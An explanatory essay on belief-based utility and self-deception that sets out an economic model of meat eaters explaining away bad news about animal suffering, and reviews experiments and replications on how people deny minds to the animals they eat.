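In equilibrium, players' beliefs must match how the game is really played, so they cannot believe whatever suits them. Two outcomes are possible if Ben's guilt depends on what he believed at the start. In one, Ann expects him to share, and he does. In the other, she expects him to keep the money, so she ends the game, and Ben, who knows what she expects, would have kept it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that players revise during the game, which puts the second outcome in doubt. Ann gives up a certain 5 when she trusts Ben, so trusting him makes sense only if t is above one half. Once Ben sees that she has trusted him, he can infer that keeping the money is worth less than 9 to him, and he shares.

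Guilt towards animals differs from Ben's guilt towards Ann because Ann's expectation is itself one of the relevant facts in the game. If Ben falls short of it, she really is disappointed, so someone who cared only about how Ann fares would have to take her expectation into account. The shopper's estimate x, by contrast, is her own belief about X, the suffering on the farm, and a hen in pain is no better off because the shopper thinks it is comfortable. The distinction between outcome-based and belief-based utility also applies to Ben. He may care about how much he really disappoints Ann, or only about his estimate of it, and in the second case he may prefer not to find out what she was hoping for. Psychological games therefore give a good reason to include other people's beliefs in a utility function, but not to replace X with x.

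Other people's beliefs also make it harder to stay ignorant. Rabin's widget maker, Henrik, now has utility that is concave in his credence that he is talented, so he would rather not know whether he is. His friend Bjorn does know, wants only the best for him, and can tell him. Bjorn would speak up if Henrik were talented, so Henrik can infer from silence that he isn't. Because a well-informed friend cares about him, Henrik learns the truth either way and is worse off on average.

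### Can these models explain anything at all?

An economist who can put any belief into a utility function, and also decide how people form it, could probably explain almost any behaviour. Leahy warns in his slides that a careless modeller can justify any choice of belief by saying that it makes the person happy. Rabin makes the same point about optimal expectations, using the example of a man who overestimates his future income and so saves too little. If the man could deceive himself about interest rates instead, he might look forward to a rich old age and save more. Rabin accepts that modellers need assumptions about which beliefs people can distort, but he says these unfamiliar assumptions are "entirely driving results". *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* gives an extreme case, in which an agent who can choose his beliefs becomes certain that he will succeed by luck alone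 and makes no effort.

Different psychological explanations can also lead to the same choice, so the choice does not show which explanation is right. Caplin's patient refuses the test if hope matters more to her when she is in fact ill. Caplin notes that she would also refuse it if she found certainty of illness much harder to bear than doubt, whether or not she was ill.

One reply is to state exactly what a model assumes about choice. An axiom is a condition on a person's preferences. If her preferences meet all the axioms, she behaves as if she were maximising a utility function of a certain form, and a violation counts against that form. Yariv's *Believe and Let Believe* (2001) provides axioms for one class of utility functions over sequences of beliefs and actions. They require, among other things, that some neutral belief has no effect on later preferences and that the person's memory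 reaches back only a limited time. The axioms make the assumptions clear but are difficult to test, because nobody can offer a person a choice between two sequences of beliefs. In Caplin's own theory, a person ranks combinations such as holding a credence of 0.5 in an event whose true probability is 0.9. He concedes that some of these combinations are not feasible for an individual and treats preferences over them as a thought experiment.

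Choices of information are easier to observe, and here the Bayesian version of the theory is quite restrictive. Eliaz and Spiegler consider a reader who, whatever she currently believes, prefers a left-leaning newspaper to a neutral one and a neutral one to a right-leaning one. Suppose the neutral paper would settle her doubts completely. The left-leaning paper sometimes convinces her that the right is correct and otherwise leaves her at some intermediate credence, while the right-leaning paper sometimes convinces her that the left is correct and otherwise leaves her at an intermediate credence. As in the earlier proof, her utility can be set to zero at both certainties, so the neutral paper is worth zero. Since she prefers the left-leaning paper to the neutral one, her utility must be positive at the intermediate credence it leaves her with. Since she likes the right-leaning paper less than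 the neutral one, her utility must be negative at the intermediate credence that paper leaves her with. From suitable starting points these two credences can be the same, so no utility function over her posterior beliefs fits her preferences.

Real people also seem to break the model's rules. Bénabou and Tirole describe two studies in which participants received feedback on how their intelligence or looks ranked against those of others. Participants who had come to think well of themselves would pay to learn their true rank, while those who had come to think badly of themselves would pay not to learn it. The Bayesian model excludes this pattern, just as it excludes the similar case of a patient who wants tests only when he expects good results. Eliaz and Spiegler favour dropping Bayesian updating, but they think the model could also be repaired by dropping expected utility or by adding the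 person's prior belief to the utility function. Bénabou and Tirole report a proof by Gottlieb that selective memory can produce such a pattern of choices. Each repair brings back some of the flexibility that critics complain about, so each needs its own evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from experiments that change what a person has to gain from a belief. In a study by Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants read the same file on a traffic accident and earned money for predicting the judge's award. The two sides' predictions were far apart when participants learned which side they would represent before reading the file, and much closer when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side may simply have drawn their attention to helpful facts, so the result does not prove that people enjoyed their mistaken beliefs. That explanation fits less easily with an experiment by Mayraz,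 who randomly made participants "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would favour them, and varied with the amount of money at stake.

Utility that is linear in beliefs remains hard to detect, since it does not change which information a Bayesian chooses. Rabin suggests watching how others manage a person's feelings, because a friend who wants to make her happy may care what she believes even when the belief will not affect what she does. A shopper whose guilt over meat is linear in her beliefs might also reveal it if her estimate of animal suffering falls when she has more meat to enjoy.

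## What happens when guilt over meat depends on believed suffering?

A shopper with belief-based utility who hears bad news about farms can feel less guilty by buying less meat or by finding a way not to believe the news. Hestermann and colleagues model this choice and use the model to predict how her beliefs about animals vary with her appetite for meat, its price and the strength of her concern. They start from the utility function U(c) − pc − wxc and add Bénabou and Tirole's idea of treating a person at different dates as separate selves.

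### Two selves and one piece of news

Self 0 hears news about X, the suffering that a unit of meat causes, perhaps by watching a slaughterhouse video or reading about whether cattle feel pain. With probability q the news is bad and implies an expected harm of xH per unit. Otherwise it is good and implies a lower expected harm, xL. Self 0 always passes good news on to Self 1. She can also pass on bad news, or she can replace it with good news by exerting mental effort k to explain the bad news away or look for evidence against it.

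Self 1 remembers only what Self 0 passed on. She forms her estimate x, buys meat and enjoys it, and later feels guilt of wxc. She buys up to the point where the enjoyment from an extra unit equals p + wx, so believed harm has the same effect as a surcharge. As before, c*(x) is the amount she buys, and V(x) is the utility she ends up with.

If her estimate falls by a small amount, V rises by that amount times w times c*(x). She also buys slightly more meat, but this adds almost nothing to her utility because she was already buying the best amount given her estimate (the envelope theorem). The benefit of a slightly lower estimate is therefore proportional to how much meat she eats, and most of the model's predictions follow from that.

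Self 1 knows her own habits. Let σ be the probability that Self 0 accepts bad news when it comes. If Self 1 remembers bad news, her estimate is xH, since Self 0 never invents any. If she remembers good news, it may be a disguised piece of bad news, and Bayes' rule gives her the estimate

x(σ) = [(1 − σ)q·xH + (1 − q)·xL] / [(1 − σ)q + (1 − q)]

When Self 0 always accepts bad news, this equals xL, and Self 1 can trust a memory of good news. When Self 0 never accepts bad news, Self 1's estimate stays at the average she would have held without any news.

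After bad news, Self 0 gets V(xH) if she accepts it and V(x(σ)) − k if she denies it. In equilibrium, she chooses the option with the higher payoff, given how much Self 1 trusts a good memory, and that trust matches how Self 0 actually behaves.

### Denial, mixing and realism

Suppose U(c) = 10c − c²/2, the price is 2, w = 1, xL = 1, xH = 5 and q = 1/2. Then c*(x) = 8 − x and V(x) = (8 − x)²/2. Accepting bad news gives a utility of 4.5. If Self 1 gives a good memory no weight, denial leaves her with an estimate of 3 and a utility of 12.5, a gain of 8. If she trusts the memory completely, her estimate is 1 and her utility is 24.5, a gain of 20.

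She therefore denies all bad news if k is 8 or less and accepts all of it if k is 20 or more. Between those values, she denies it just often enough for the gain from denial to equal k. If she always accepted bad news, Self 1 would trust her and the gain from denial would exceed k, but if she always denied it, Self 1 would not believe her and the gain would be less than k.

| Cost of denial (k) | Share of bad news she accepts | Estimate when she remembers good news | Meat she eats after bad news |
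|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 3 | 5 |
| 13.5 | Two thirds | 2 | 3 if she accepts it, 6 if she denies it |
| 20 or more | All | 1 | 3 |

Hestermann and colleagues prove that these three cases always occur in this order as k rises, and that each shopper has only one equilibrium. In Bénabou and Tirole's models, a habit of denial can sustain itself by making bad decisions less harmful. In Hestermann and colleagues' model, Self 0 ignores that harm, so the habit only makes further denial less rewarding.

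With k at 5, the shopper eats five units of meat after bad news instead of the three she would eat if she were honest with herself, so the true harm is 25 instead of 15. After good news she also eats five units, instead of seven, because she doesn't trust her memory of it. Averaged over good and bad news, she eats five units either way. But denial raises the average harm from 11 to 15, because she no longer eats less when the animals suffer more.

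Self 1's distrust of her memories limits the harm. If she believed every memory, her estimate after denial would be 1, she would eat seven units, and the harm would be 35. Denial would then be worthwhile at any k below 20.

### The assumption that makes denial possible

Self 0 lets Self 1 believe that the expected harm is 3, although she knows it is 5. She does this because she cares how guilty Self 1 will feel and gives no weight to the harm itself. In the terms used earlier for the keeper of hens, she is a later-estimate agent, since she picks the option that will make things look best afterwards.

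Suppose instead that Self 0 valued the true outcome. Denial would still lead Self 1 to buy c*(x), but Self 0 would count the harm at xH:

U(c*(x)) − (p + w·xH)·c*(x)

This expression is highest when x equals xH, because Self 1 then buys the best amount given the bad news. In the example, denial would give Self 0 a utility of 2.5 before subtracting the cost k, while acceptance would give her 4.5. She would accept the news even if k were zero, so the model would contain no self-deception.

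The two assumptions differ only in how Self 0 treats the news, and economists who study animals use both. Treich (2025), in *Animal Economics*, writes a person's utility as her material utility plus a weighted sum of the animals' own utilities, which depend on how the animals really fare. A person with that utility function has no motive to mislead herself about farms.

A shopper may also care about both the harm and her belief about it. In an appendix, Hestermann and colleagues replace the two selves with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which she can adopt any estimate between xL and xH without effort, and no later self distrusts it. After bad news, she adopts the estimate that maximises a weighted average of two utilities from the same purchase. The first, V(x), counts guilt at the level she feels, and the second, which has weight α, counts the harm at xH.

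In the example, if α is below about 0.64, she adopts the most comfortable estimate, 1, and eats seven units. As α rises above that, her estimate moves gradually towards the truth. At α = 0.8, she believes the harm is 4 and eats four units.

Hestermann and colleagues conclude that the shopper is fully realistic if she puts enough weight on the true harm, but in the example that weight must be 1. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's original model, a small error does very little harm compared with the relief it brings, so some self-deception is worthwhile as long as she gives her feelings any weight. The exception is when the bad news would make her give up meat, because a slightly more optimistic belief would then bring no relief. If she has to fool a later self, and doing so itself lowers her utility, she accepts the news once k is high enough, even if she cares only about her feelings.

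### Appetite and price

A shopper with a stronger taste for meat eats more at any given estimate of suffering, so she gains more from denying bad news. Suppose two shoppers both have w = 1 and k = 12, but one has the enjoyment function 8c − c²/2 and the other has 12c − c²/2. At an estimate of x, the first eats 6 − x units. She gains at most 12 from denial, so she accepts the bad news and eats one unit. The second eats 10 − x units and gains at least 12, so she denies the news, holds an estimate of 3 and eats seven units. She would have eaten five if she had accepted it, so denial widens the gap between the two shoppers from four units to six.

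We should therefore expect people who eat more meat to believe that animals suffer less, even when everyone has heard the same news and cares equally about animals. In a survey of 3,054 people reported by Treich, respondents underestimated the suffering of farm animals on average, and those who ate more meat underestimated it more. A survey can't establish whether appetite for meat shaped their beliefs, because people who think animals suffer little also have less reason to eat less meat.

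Price is more useful for separating the two explanations. The price of meat need not contain any information about how animals feel, so in a standard model a price change doesn't affect beliefs about suffering. In Hestermann and colleagues' model, a higher price makes shoppers more realistic about suffering because they eat less meat and have less guilt to escape, so denial is no longer worthwhile.

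This table uses the original example with k at 5. The third column gives the average amount of meat a shopper eats after bad news, allowing for the chance that she denies it. The last column gives how much someone eats if her estimate stays at 3 whatever the price.

| Price | Share of bad news she accepts | Average meat after bad news | Meat with a fixed estimate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 5 | 5 |
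| 3.5 | None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.7 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 52% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5.84 | All | 0 | 1.2 |

Up to a price of 3.5, she denies everything and responds to price like any other shopper with an estimate of 3. At about 5.84, she starts to accept all bad news. Between those prices her consumption falls by 3.5 units, compared with about 2.3 units for a shopper whose estimate stays at 3. Hestermann and colleagues divide the fall into two parts. A shopper who had been realistic all along would have cut back by 1.5 units, from 1.5 to none. The other two units are how much more she eats at the lower price in denial than she would if she accepted the news.

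This extra response comes from people who have heard bad news. As the price rises and denial becomes less common, a shopper who has heard good news can trust it more. Her estimate falls from 3 to 1 over the same range of prices, so her consumption falls only from 3.5 units to about 3.2. In a group split equally between good and bad news, the two effects cancel exactly up to a price of 5, because demand in the example is a straight line. If conditions on farms are bad and everyone has heard so, there is no offsetting effect, and demand is more sensitive to price than in the standard model.

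In the appendix version of the model, with α at 0.8, raising the price from 2 to 3 also raises the shopper's estimate, from 4 to about 4.3, so the effect does not depend on the story about two selves.

### Taxes on meat

In his 2025 chapter on the meat paradox, Treich applies the model to meat taxes, which affect the shopper by raising the price. In the example, where the price starts at 2, a tax of up to 1.5 makes her buy less but leaves her in denial. A larger tax also makes her more willing to accept bad news. A government that extrapolated from the response to small price changes would underestimate how much a heavy tax reduces consumption among people in denial.

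These results help predict what a tax would do, but not how high it should be. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *The animal welfare levy*, base a tax on how farming affects the animals themselves. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the levy becomes a subsidy if the animal's life is worth living. The taxes they calculate are higher for chickens and pigs than for cows, and would make a majority of the most intensive farms unprofitable. The levy would be needed even if shoppers felt no guilt, and whether policy should also count their guilt as a harm is a separate question.

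### Stronger guilt can bring more denial

One might expect a shopper who cares more about animals to be more honest with herself about them. In the model this depends on how easily she can eat less. A rise in w makes every unit of believed harm hurt more, so the gain from denial changes in proportion to

xH·c*(xH) − x·c*(x)

where x is her estimate after denial. The first term is the total harm she would believe she causes if she accepted the news, and the second is the total she believes she causes if she denies it. If the first is larger, stronger guilt makes denial more attractive.

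When a shopkeeper raises a price, he takes in more money if customers cut their purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rose, and less if they cut them by a larger proportion. Economists call demand inelastic in the first case and elastic in the second. Here, the harm a shopper believes each unit of meat causes takes the place of the price. Hestermann and colleagues prove that stronger guilt makes her less realistic if her demand is inelastic at every level of consumption, and more realistic if it is elastic at every level.

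A person who eats four units of meat whatever she believes has completely inelastic demand. Lowering her estimate of the suffering per unit from 5 to 3 reduces her guilt by 8w, so the more she cares, the more she gains from denying the news. At the opposite extreme is someone who would give up meat if she accepted the news. Accepting it leaves her with no guilt however much she cares, while denying it leaves her eating meat with some guilt, which grows with w. Stronger concern therefore makes her more willing to accept the news.

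The running example falls between the two cases, because demand is inelastic when the shopper eats more than four units and elastic when she eats fewer. With k at 5, she accepts all bad news if w is at most one sixth, because she has little guilt to avoid. She denies all of it if w is between about 0.39 and 1.61, and accepts all of it again once w reaches about 4.84. People with moderate concern for animals therefore deceive themselves most thoroughly, because they feel bad about eating meat but don't care enough to stop.

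Animal groups often campaign with shocking images, such as comparisons between meat and human bodies, that give little information about farms. Hestermann and colleagues hypothesize that such images may raise w without changing what people know, which could explain why the campaigns have had limited success. In the example, a campaign that raised w from 0.1 to 1 would turn a realist into a denier, but she would also eat less meat because the harm she still believes in would trouble her more.

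Better conditions on farms have a similarly uncertain effect on honesty. A shopper who always denied bad news would also distrust good news. If xH is extremely high, that distrust would keep her estimate high enough that she would eat no meat anyway. Denial would then gain her nothing, so she cannot deny all bad news in equilibrium. In the example, with k at 5, she accepts 38% of bad news when xH is 11, but none when a reform has lowered it to 5. Hestermann and colleagues prove that a lower xH never reduces her welfare as she feels it. But after bad news, the reform raises the average true harm from about 22 to 25 because she eats so much more meat.

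### Who wants to know

The shopper can decide in advance whether to watch the video or read the report. Without information, her estimate is 3 and her utility is 12.5. If she accepts whatever she learns, her utility is equally likely to be 4.5 or 24.5, which averages 14.5. She therefore gains 2 on average from being informed, like the meat buyer in the earlier example.

If k is 5, however, she will deny bad news, and her estimate will be 3 whatever she sees. The information will not change how much meat she buys, but half the time she will lose 5 units of utility explaining it away. This lowers her average utility by 2.5, to 10, so she would give up as much as 2.5 to avoid the information.

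Hestermann and colleagues prove that shoppers who always deny bad news strictly prefer to have no information. They avoid it only because they foresee the effort of denying bad news, and not because of concave utility, since V is convex. In the example, shoppers who deny some of their bad news avoid information if k is below 16 and seek it if k is higher.

If the shopper with k at 5 could promise herself to accept whatever she learned, her utility would be 14.5 instead of 10. But she could not keep the promise, because if Self 1 trusted it, Self 0 would gain 20 in utility by denying bad news and lose 5.

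Deniers do not want to know what happens on farms, so their interests coincide with those of meat producers who would rather not show them. This differs from many models of persuasion, in which one side wants to hide something that the other wants to find out. Hestermann and colleagues mention the "ag-gag" laws that several American states have considered. These laws restrict whistleblowing in agriculture, and critics say they serve to keep consumers ignorant.

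### Denial as a shared habit

So far each shopper has thought only about her own meat. In an extension of the model, she also minds what other people eat, and their purchases can remind her of news that she has suppressed. There are n other shoppers just like her, and all of them receive the same news. Her utility is now

U(c) − pc − wxc − ξxC

where C is the total amount of meat the others eat and ξ is how much she minds the harm they cause. Everyone decides how to treat the news, then buys meat, then sees what the others bought and revises her estimate if their purchases reveal anything. Hestermann and colleagues assume that she cannot deceive herself a second time at this stage, because other people's behaviour is harder to explain away than the original news.

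Collective realism is then always an equilibrium if people would eat some meat without any news. Suppose that in the running example everyone else accepts the bad news and eats three units. A shopper who denies it believes that the harm is 1 and eats seven units, but she realises that the news was bad when she sees what the others ate. She then feels guilty about a harm of 5 on each of her seven units. Leaving out the harm that others cause, which is the same either way, her utility is −3.5 before the cost of denial, compared with 4.5 if she had accepted the news. She therefore accepts it even if k is zero, although she would have denied it on her own.

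If everyone else denies the news, they all eat five units, just as they would after good news. Their purchases tell her nothing, so she can hold on to an estimate of 3. She also has an additional reason to do so, because accepting the news would make all the meat around her seem worse. She denies the news if

V(3) − V(5) + ξn·(5 − 3)·5 ≥ k

which is 8 + 10ξn ≥ k. With ξ at 0.1, this becomes 8 + n ≥ k. Someone with k at 25 would be fully realistic on her own, but among 17 or more others who deny the news, she can do no better than join them. The same group would also have an equilibrium in which everyone accepts it. Two communities with identical tastes, news and concern for animals could therefore hold different beliefs and eat different amounts of meat.

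Hestermann and colleagues introduce the last term of the formula as genuine concern for animals, whoever causes the suffering. But the term contains x, the shopper's own estimate of the harm, so she can reduce her distress about other people's meat by believing that it does less harm. This makes denial more tempting in a larger group. If the term contained the true harm X instead, her distress about others' consumption would not depend on what she believed, and it would give her no extra reason to deceive herself.

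Collective realism depends on everyone being able to infer others' beliefs from what they eat. This is easy in the extension because all the shoppers are identical and know it. A real shopper who sees her neighbours eating little meat can attribute it to thrift or health, so she may remain in denial herself.

### Limits of the model

In the model, news is either good or bad. Hestermann and colleagues argue that this simplification is harmless, because a shopper who could receive many reports would treat those above some level as bad and the rest as good. But a person can also accept part of a report, for example by believing that the cages are real but unusual. In the main model, the shopper either passes the news on or replaces it completely, although the appendix version allows partial distortion.

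A meat eater has no reason to hide good news about farms from herself, so she always accepts it. A vegetarian has no reason to distort the news either, because she eats no meat and so feels no guilt whatever she believes about farms. The basic model leaves out pride in a sacrifice and the wish to believe that it was necessary. People may also exaggerate harm to persuade others to behave better, as some do in a model by Foerster and van der Weele.

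The model also makes guilt proportional to the estimate, and its results on information depend on this. Suppose the guilt on each unit is x²/4 instead of x, so that severe suffering weighs more heavily. In the example, a shopper who accepts all news would then have an average utility of about 15.8 if informed and 16.5 if not. She would prefer not to know even though she never deceives herself, so information avoidance would be weaker evidence of denial than in the original model.

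The cost k may also vary with the setting. In 2008, 63.5% of voters in California backed a measure to reduce the confinement of farm animals, while products from the systems it banned dominated the state's market. Hestermann and colleagues suggest that denial is easier in a shop, where little reminds people of the animals, than in a vote about them. They also offer an explanation without self-deception. People may see animal welfare as a public good, which they are reluctant to pay for alone but willing to support through a law that applies to everyone.

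## Do people's beliefs about animals bend to what they eat?

The model of the guilty shopper predicts that people who eat more meat believe animals suffer less. The survey of 3,054 people that Treich presented found this pattern, and so did other surveys. Hestermann and colleagues cite Rothgerber, who found that people who eat more meat are more likely to agree that animals "do not feel pain the same way humans do". In surveys by Bilewicz and co-authors, meat eaters distinguished the emotions of animals raised for meat from those of other animals, while vegetarians did not.

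In all these surveys, people may simply have different information about farms. Appetite is also unlikely to explain all of the underestimation, since Leach and co-authors found in 2023 that vegetarians and vegans underestimate animals' minds about as much as meat eaters do. Ben De Groeve points out this finding in the peer reviews published with *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"* (Chambers, 2024).

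An experimenter can learn more by changing how much a person gains from a belief but not the evidence she has for it. If her estimate reflects only what she knows, it should not change.

### Changing the motive

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked them about their concern for animals and about the moral status and mental states of a cow. Participants who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating dried beef doesn't teach people anything about how cattle live, so different information cannot explain the difference between the groups.

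The effect on beliefs about the cow's mind was much less clear. Loughnan and his co-authors report only an indirect effect, inferred from the relationships among their measures. Hestermann and colleagues note that the snack did not significantly change participants' beliefs about cows' intelligence or their capacity for states such as happiness and pain. In the shopper's formula, eating beef seems to have lowered something like w, the concern for animals, more than x, the estimate of their suffering.

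In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) came closer to the model with an experiment on 128 Australian students. Each student saw a picture of a cow or a sheep and rated, from 1 to 7, how much it had each of 18 mental capacities, including pain, fear and reasoning. After about 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students were told they might have to eat meat in a study of consumer behaviour, and eight declined. The other 120 wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, some expecting to taste that meat and the others an apple. While the experimenter was out fetching plates, the students rated the second animal, the one whose meat they had written about.

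The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those who expected meat, but only from 4.40 to 4.38 among those who expected an apple. A difference this large between the two changes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Both groups wrote the same essay, so thinking about animals as raw material for the meat industry cannot alone explain the fall. All the students had agreed to eat meat before they learned which food they would get, so the groups did not differ in their willingness to eat it. None of the students guessed the purpose of the study when questioned afterwards.

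The evidence about feelings is weaker. Bastian and colleagues attribute the fall in ratings to cognitive dissonance, which lowering the rating should relieve. Students whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative emotion, with a correlation of −0.19 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). But the students waiting for meat did not feel significantly worse than those waiting for an apple. Bastian and colleagues reply that the students had already had a chance to relieve their discomfort by rating the animal. That may be right, but the researchers could also have counted a worse mood in the meat group as a sign of dissonance. A better test would let only some students rate the animal before reporting their mood.

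### An animal the participants would never eat

Calling an animal food may change how people see it, even if they don't eat it themselves and so have nothing to justify. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tested this with 80 Americans who had never been to Papua New Guinea. They used four descriptions of Bennett's tree kangaroo, presented as an animal found only in that country. One described only the animal, and another added that it often dies when storms knock it out of trees. In the other two, local people eat the animal, either after hunting it or after finding it dead beneath the trees.

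Participants who read that people eat the tree kangaroo thought it would suffer less if harmed. Whether people hunted the animal or collected it made no difference, and mentioning deaths in storms, without any eating, did not lower the ratings. Lower ratings of suffering went with lower moral concern, although the direct effect of the food label on concern was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097). The experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so its estimates of the size of these effects are rough.

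Hestermann and colleagues cite this experiment as causal evidence that people see less capacity to suffer in animals used as food. It is poor evidence for their own explanation, because an American who has never tasted tree kangaroo has no guilt to escape. Bratanova and colleagues chose the animal for that reason. Their explanation is that once people think of an animal as food, they pay attention to its flavour and tenderness and think less about pain. When participants completed open-ended sentences about the tree kangaroo, those who had read about eating it mentioned food an average of 1.65 times, compared with 0.03 times for the others. Participants may also have inferred something from the description, for example that people who know the animal well see nothing wrong with eating it.

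This complicates the experiment with beef and apples. Both groups wrote about meat, but a student expecting roast lamb probably thinks of lamb as food more vividly than one expecting an apple. Some of the fall in her rating could come from that rather than from a wish to feel better. Bratanova and colleagues accept that both processes probably operate in ordinary life. They add that attention alone should make people overlook every quality unrelated to food, such as an animal's fur colour, while a motive to avoid discomfort would specifically affect their beliefs about its capacity to suffer.

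### How well the findings replicate

The best-tested result comes from another experiment by Bastian and colleagues. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a lamb in a field, with a caption saying it would move to other paddocks and graze. After a short break, they saw the other animal, also in a field, with a caption saying it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On average, they rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for slaughter lower, at 4.08 compared with 4.30 for the other animal.

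Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this with 959 American meat eaters and found the effect again. Theirs was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected any data, so the researchers could not adjust the analysis to suit the result. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two further studies with preregistered predictions. They asked participants to choose a meat dish to cook that week, then reminded them that animals suffer for meat, usually with a picture of a cow or pig being slaughtered.

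| Experiment | Reminder | Meat eaters analysed | Fall in average rating (scale of 1 to 7) | Reported effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | Words | 66 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Words | 959 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | Words and slaughter picture | 311 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | Words and slaughter picture | 117 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
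| Tan and colleagues, second study | Words | 115 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.04 |

The effect sizes in the last column make the results look more different than they are. An effect size is a difference divided by a measure of how much people vary. Bastian and colleagues and Jacobs and colleagues appear to have divided by the variation in how much each person's rating changed. Tan and colleagues appear to have divided by the variation in the ratings themselves, which is larger. Dividing by the variation in ratings would make the result from Jacobs and colleagues about 0.15 as well. In every row but the last, ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.22 points, at most about 4% of the length of the scale.

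In both the original experiment and the registered report, participants always rated the grazing animal first, so anything that lowers a second rating, such as boredom, would look like denial. The first study by Tan and colleagues removes this problem, because some participants saw the slaughter first, and the order made no difference. The students who expected an apple also rated two animals, and their second rating was not appreciably lower.

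In their second study, Tan and colleagues asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general instead of "this animal". The general question is closer to the shopper's estimate, which is about farm animals as a group. It may also explain why words alone had no significant effect, if a caption changes how people see one particular animal more than what they believe about its kind. But the words-only group was small, and its result did not differ significantly from that of the group who saw the slaughter picture.

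The registered report shows that meat eaters rate an animal's mind slightly lower when they read that it will become meat. It does not show that appetite is the reason, because all the participants ate meat and the two captions differed in what would happen to the animal, not in what the participant would eat. Vegetarians would be a natural comparison, since Jacobs and colleagues write that they should not show the effect on the dissonance account. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat more meat. In Tan and colleagues' second study, participants who were more committed to eating meat lowered their ratings more, as the shopper model predicts, but commitment made no significant difference in their first study.

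Their results on concern for animals were no more consistent. This isn't surprising if people with moderate concern deceive themselves most, as in the earlier example, because a test for a steady rise or fall would miss that pattern.

The experiment with beef and apples would best support the model if it held up, because it changes what people expect to eat. Jacobs and colleagues did not try to replicate it. Its results also fit poorly with those of the experiment they did repeat. Students who wrote about meat production while expecting an apple did not lower their ratings, but students who only read a caption about slaughter did. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the caption was more graphic, with words such as "killed" and "butchered", and that expecting an apple let students stop thinking of themselves as meat eaters. Both explanations are plausible, but Bastian and colleagues offered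 them after seeing the results.

### Animals compared with people

Jacobs and colleagues also repeated a study of 32 species, from gorillas to houseflies. Animals rated higher for mind were rated lower for edibility, with a correlation of −0.45, close to the original −0.42. Hestermann and colleagues reproduce the original pattern as part of their case for motivated beliefs.

A correlation across species has simpler explanations. People may choose not to eat animals they think are clever, and some animals that people eat, such as prawns, may really have simpler minds than dogs and monkeys. The choice of species also matters. Jacobs and colleagues report that Possidónio and co-authors found no such correlation in a set of mostly mammals and birds. In the reviews published with Chambers, Florian Lange asked whether the correlation could be an artefact of the animals selected, and how well the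 ratings measured people's perceptions.

When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of species, the correlation between mind and edibility shrank to −0.06, so people who attributed more mind to animals in general were hardly less willing to eat them. They did say they would feel worse about eating animals, but that correlation was also modest, at 0.25. In the shopper model, by contrast, differences in the estimate x lead directly to differences in how much meat people eat.

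### Accepting the fact and giving it less weight

People can keep eating meat without changing their beliefs about animals if they give those beliefs less weight. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Piazza and Loughnan in which participants thought about an animal they ate, such as a pig, or one that people eat only in other cultures, such as a tapir. Some heard that the animal was intelligent and inquisitive, and others that it was not. The description changed how much of a mind participants attributed to the animal in both cases. It also affected whether they thought it acceptable to farm and eat the animal eaten only in other cultures, but not the one they ate themselves.

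So these participants believed what they heard about pigs but did not let it affect their view of pork. This fits the dried beef result, where the cow's moral status fell more clearly than beliefs about its mind. Lowering w relieves guilt just as lowering x does, and it may be easier, since no fact about pigs can prove that someone cares too little about them. The shopper model excludes this possibility because it holds w fixed.

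### Looking away

Some people avoid information about animal farming, so they have no need to explain it away. Hestermann and colleagues describe a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma by Bell and co-authors, in which about a third preferred looking at a blank screen to seeing information about how farmers raise pigs. A blank screen is a good alternative for such a test because people wouldn't choose it for entertainment. Many of those who chose it said they did not want to feel guilty when they bought meat in future. Onwezen and van der Weele found that a similar share, 27%, admitted to deliberately staying ignorant about animal farming. These motives are self-reported, although it is hard to see why people would invent such unflattering ones.

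In five studies of meat eaters, Leach and colleagues tested whether people more committed to eating meat are more likely to avoid information about food animals' minds. They measured commitment with statements such as "I don't want to eat meals without meat". Among 311 British adults, those more committed to meat were more likely to say they would rather not know about food animals' sentience, with a correlation of 0.26. In two further studies with 429 people in total, participants rated their interest in reading about the minds of pigs and dogs. More committed meat eaters were less interested in articles about clever pigs, but no less interested in articles about clever dogs or articles suggesting that pigs are unintelligent.

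Two studies then measured behaviour. In total, 707 people browsed a mock website, which was an online butcher's shop in one study and a scientific article in the other. As they browsed, windows popped up with facts about animals' minds, such as pigs' ability to plan and use tools. More committed meat eaters closed the windows about farm animals sooner, but not those about dogs, cats and horses. Commitment to meat did not significantly predict who clicked the windows' link to further information, but only 42 people clicked it, so the test had little chance of finding a difference.

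The comparison with dogs rules out the explanation that keen meat eaters are less curious about animals in general. But Leach and colleagues measured commitment to meat and did not change it, so the direction of causation is unclear. Something else, such as a farming background, could make people both fond of meat and uninterested in reading about pigs. The article titles also stated the main finding, so a participant who turned down an article about pigs recognising what a mirror shows had already learned that they can, and did not want to dwell on it.

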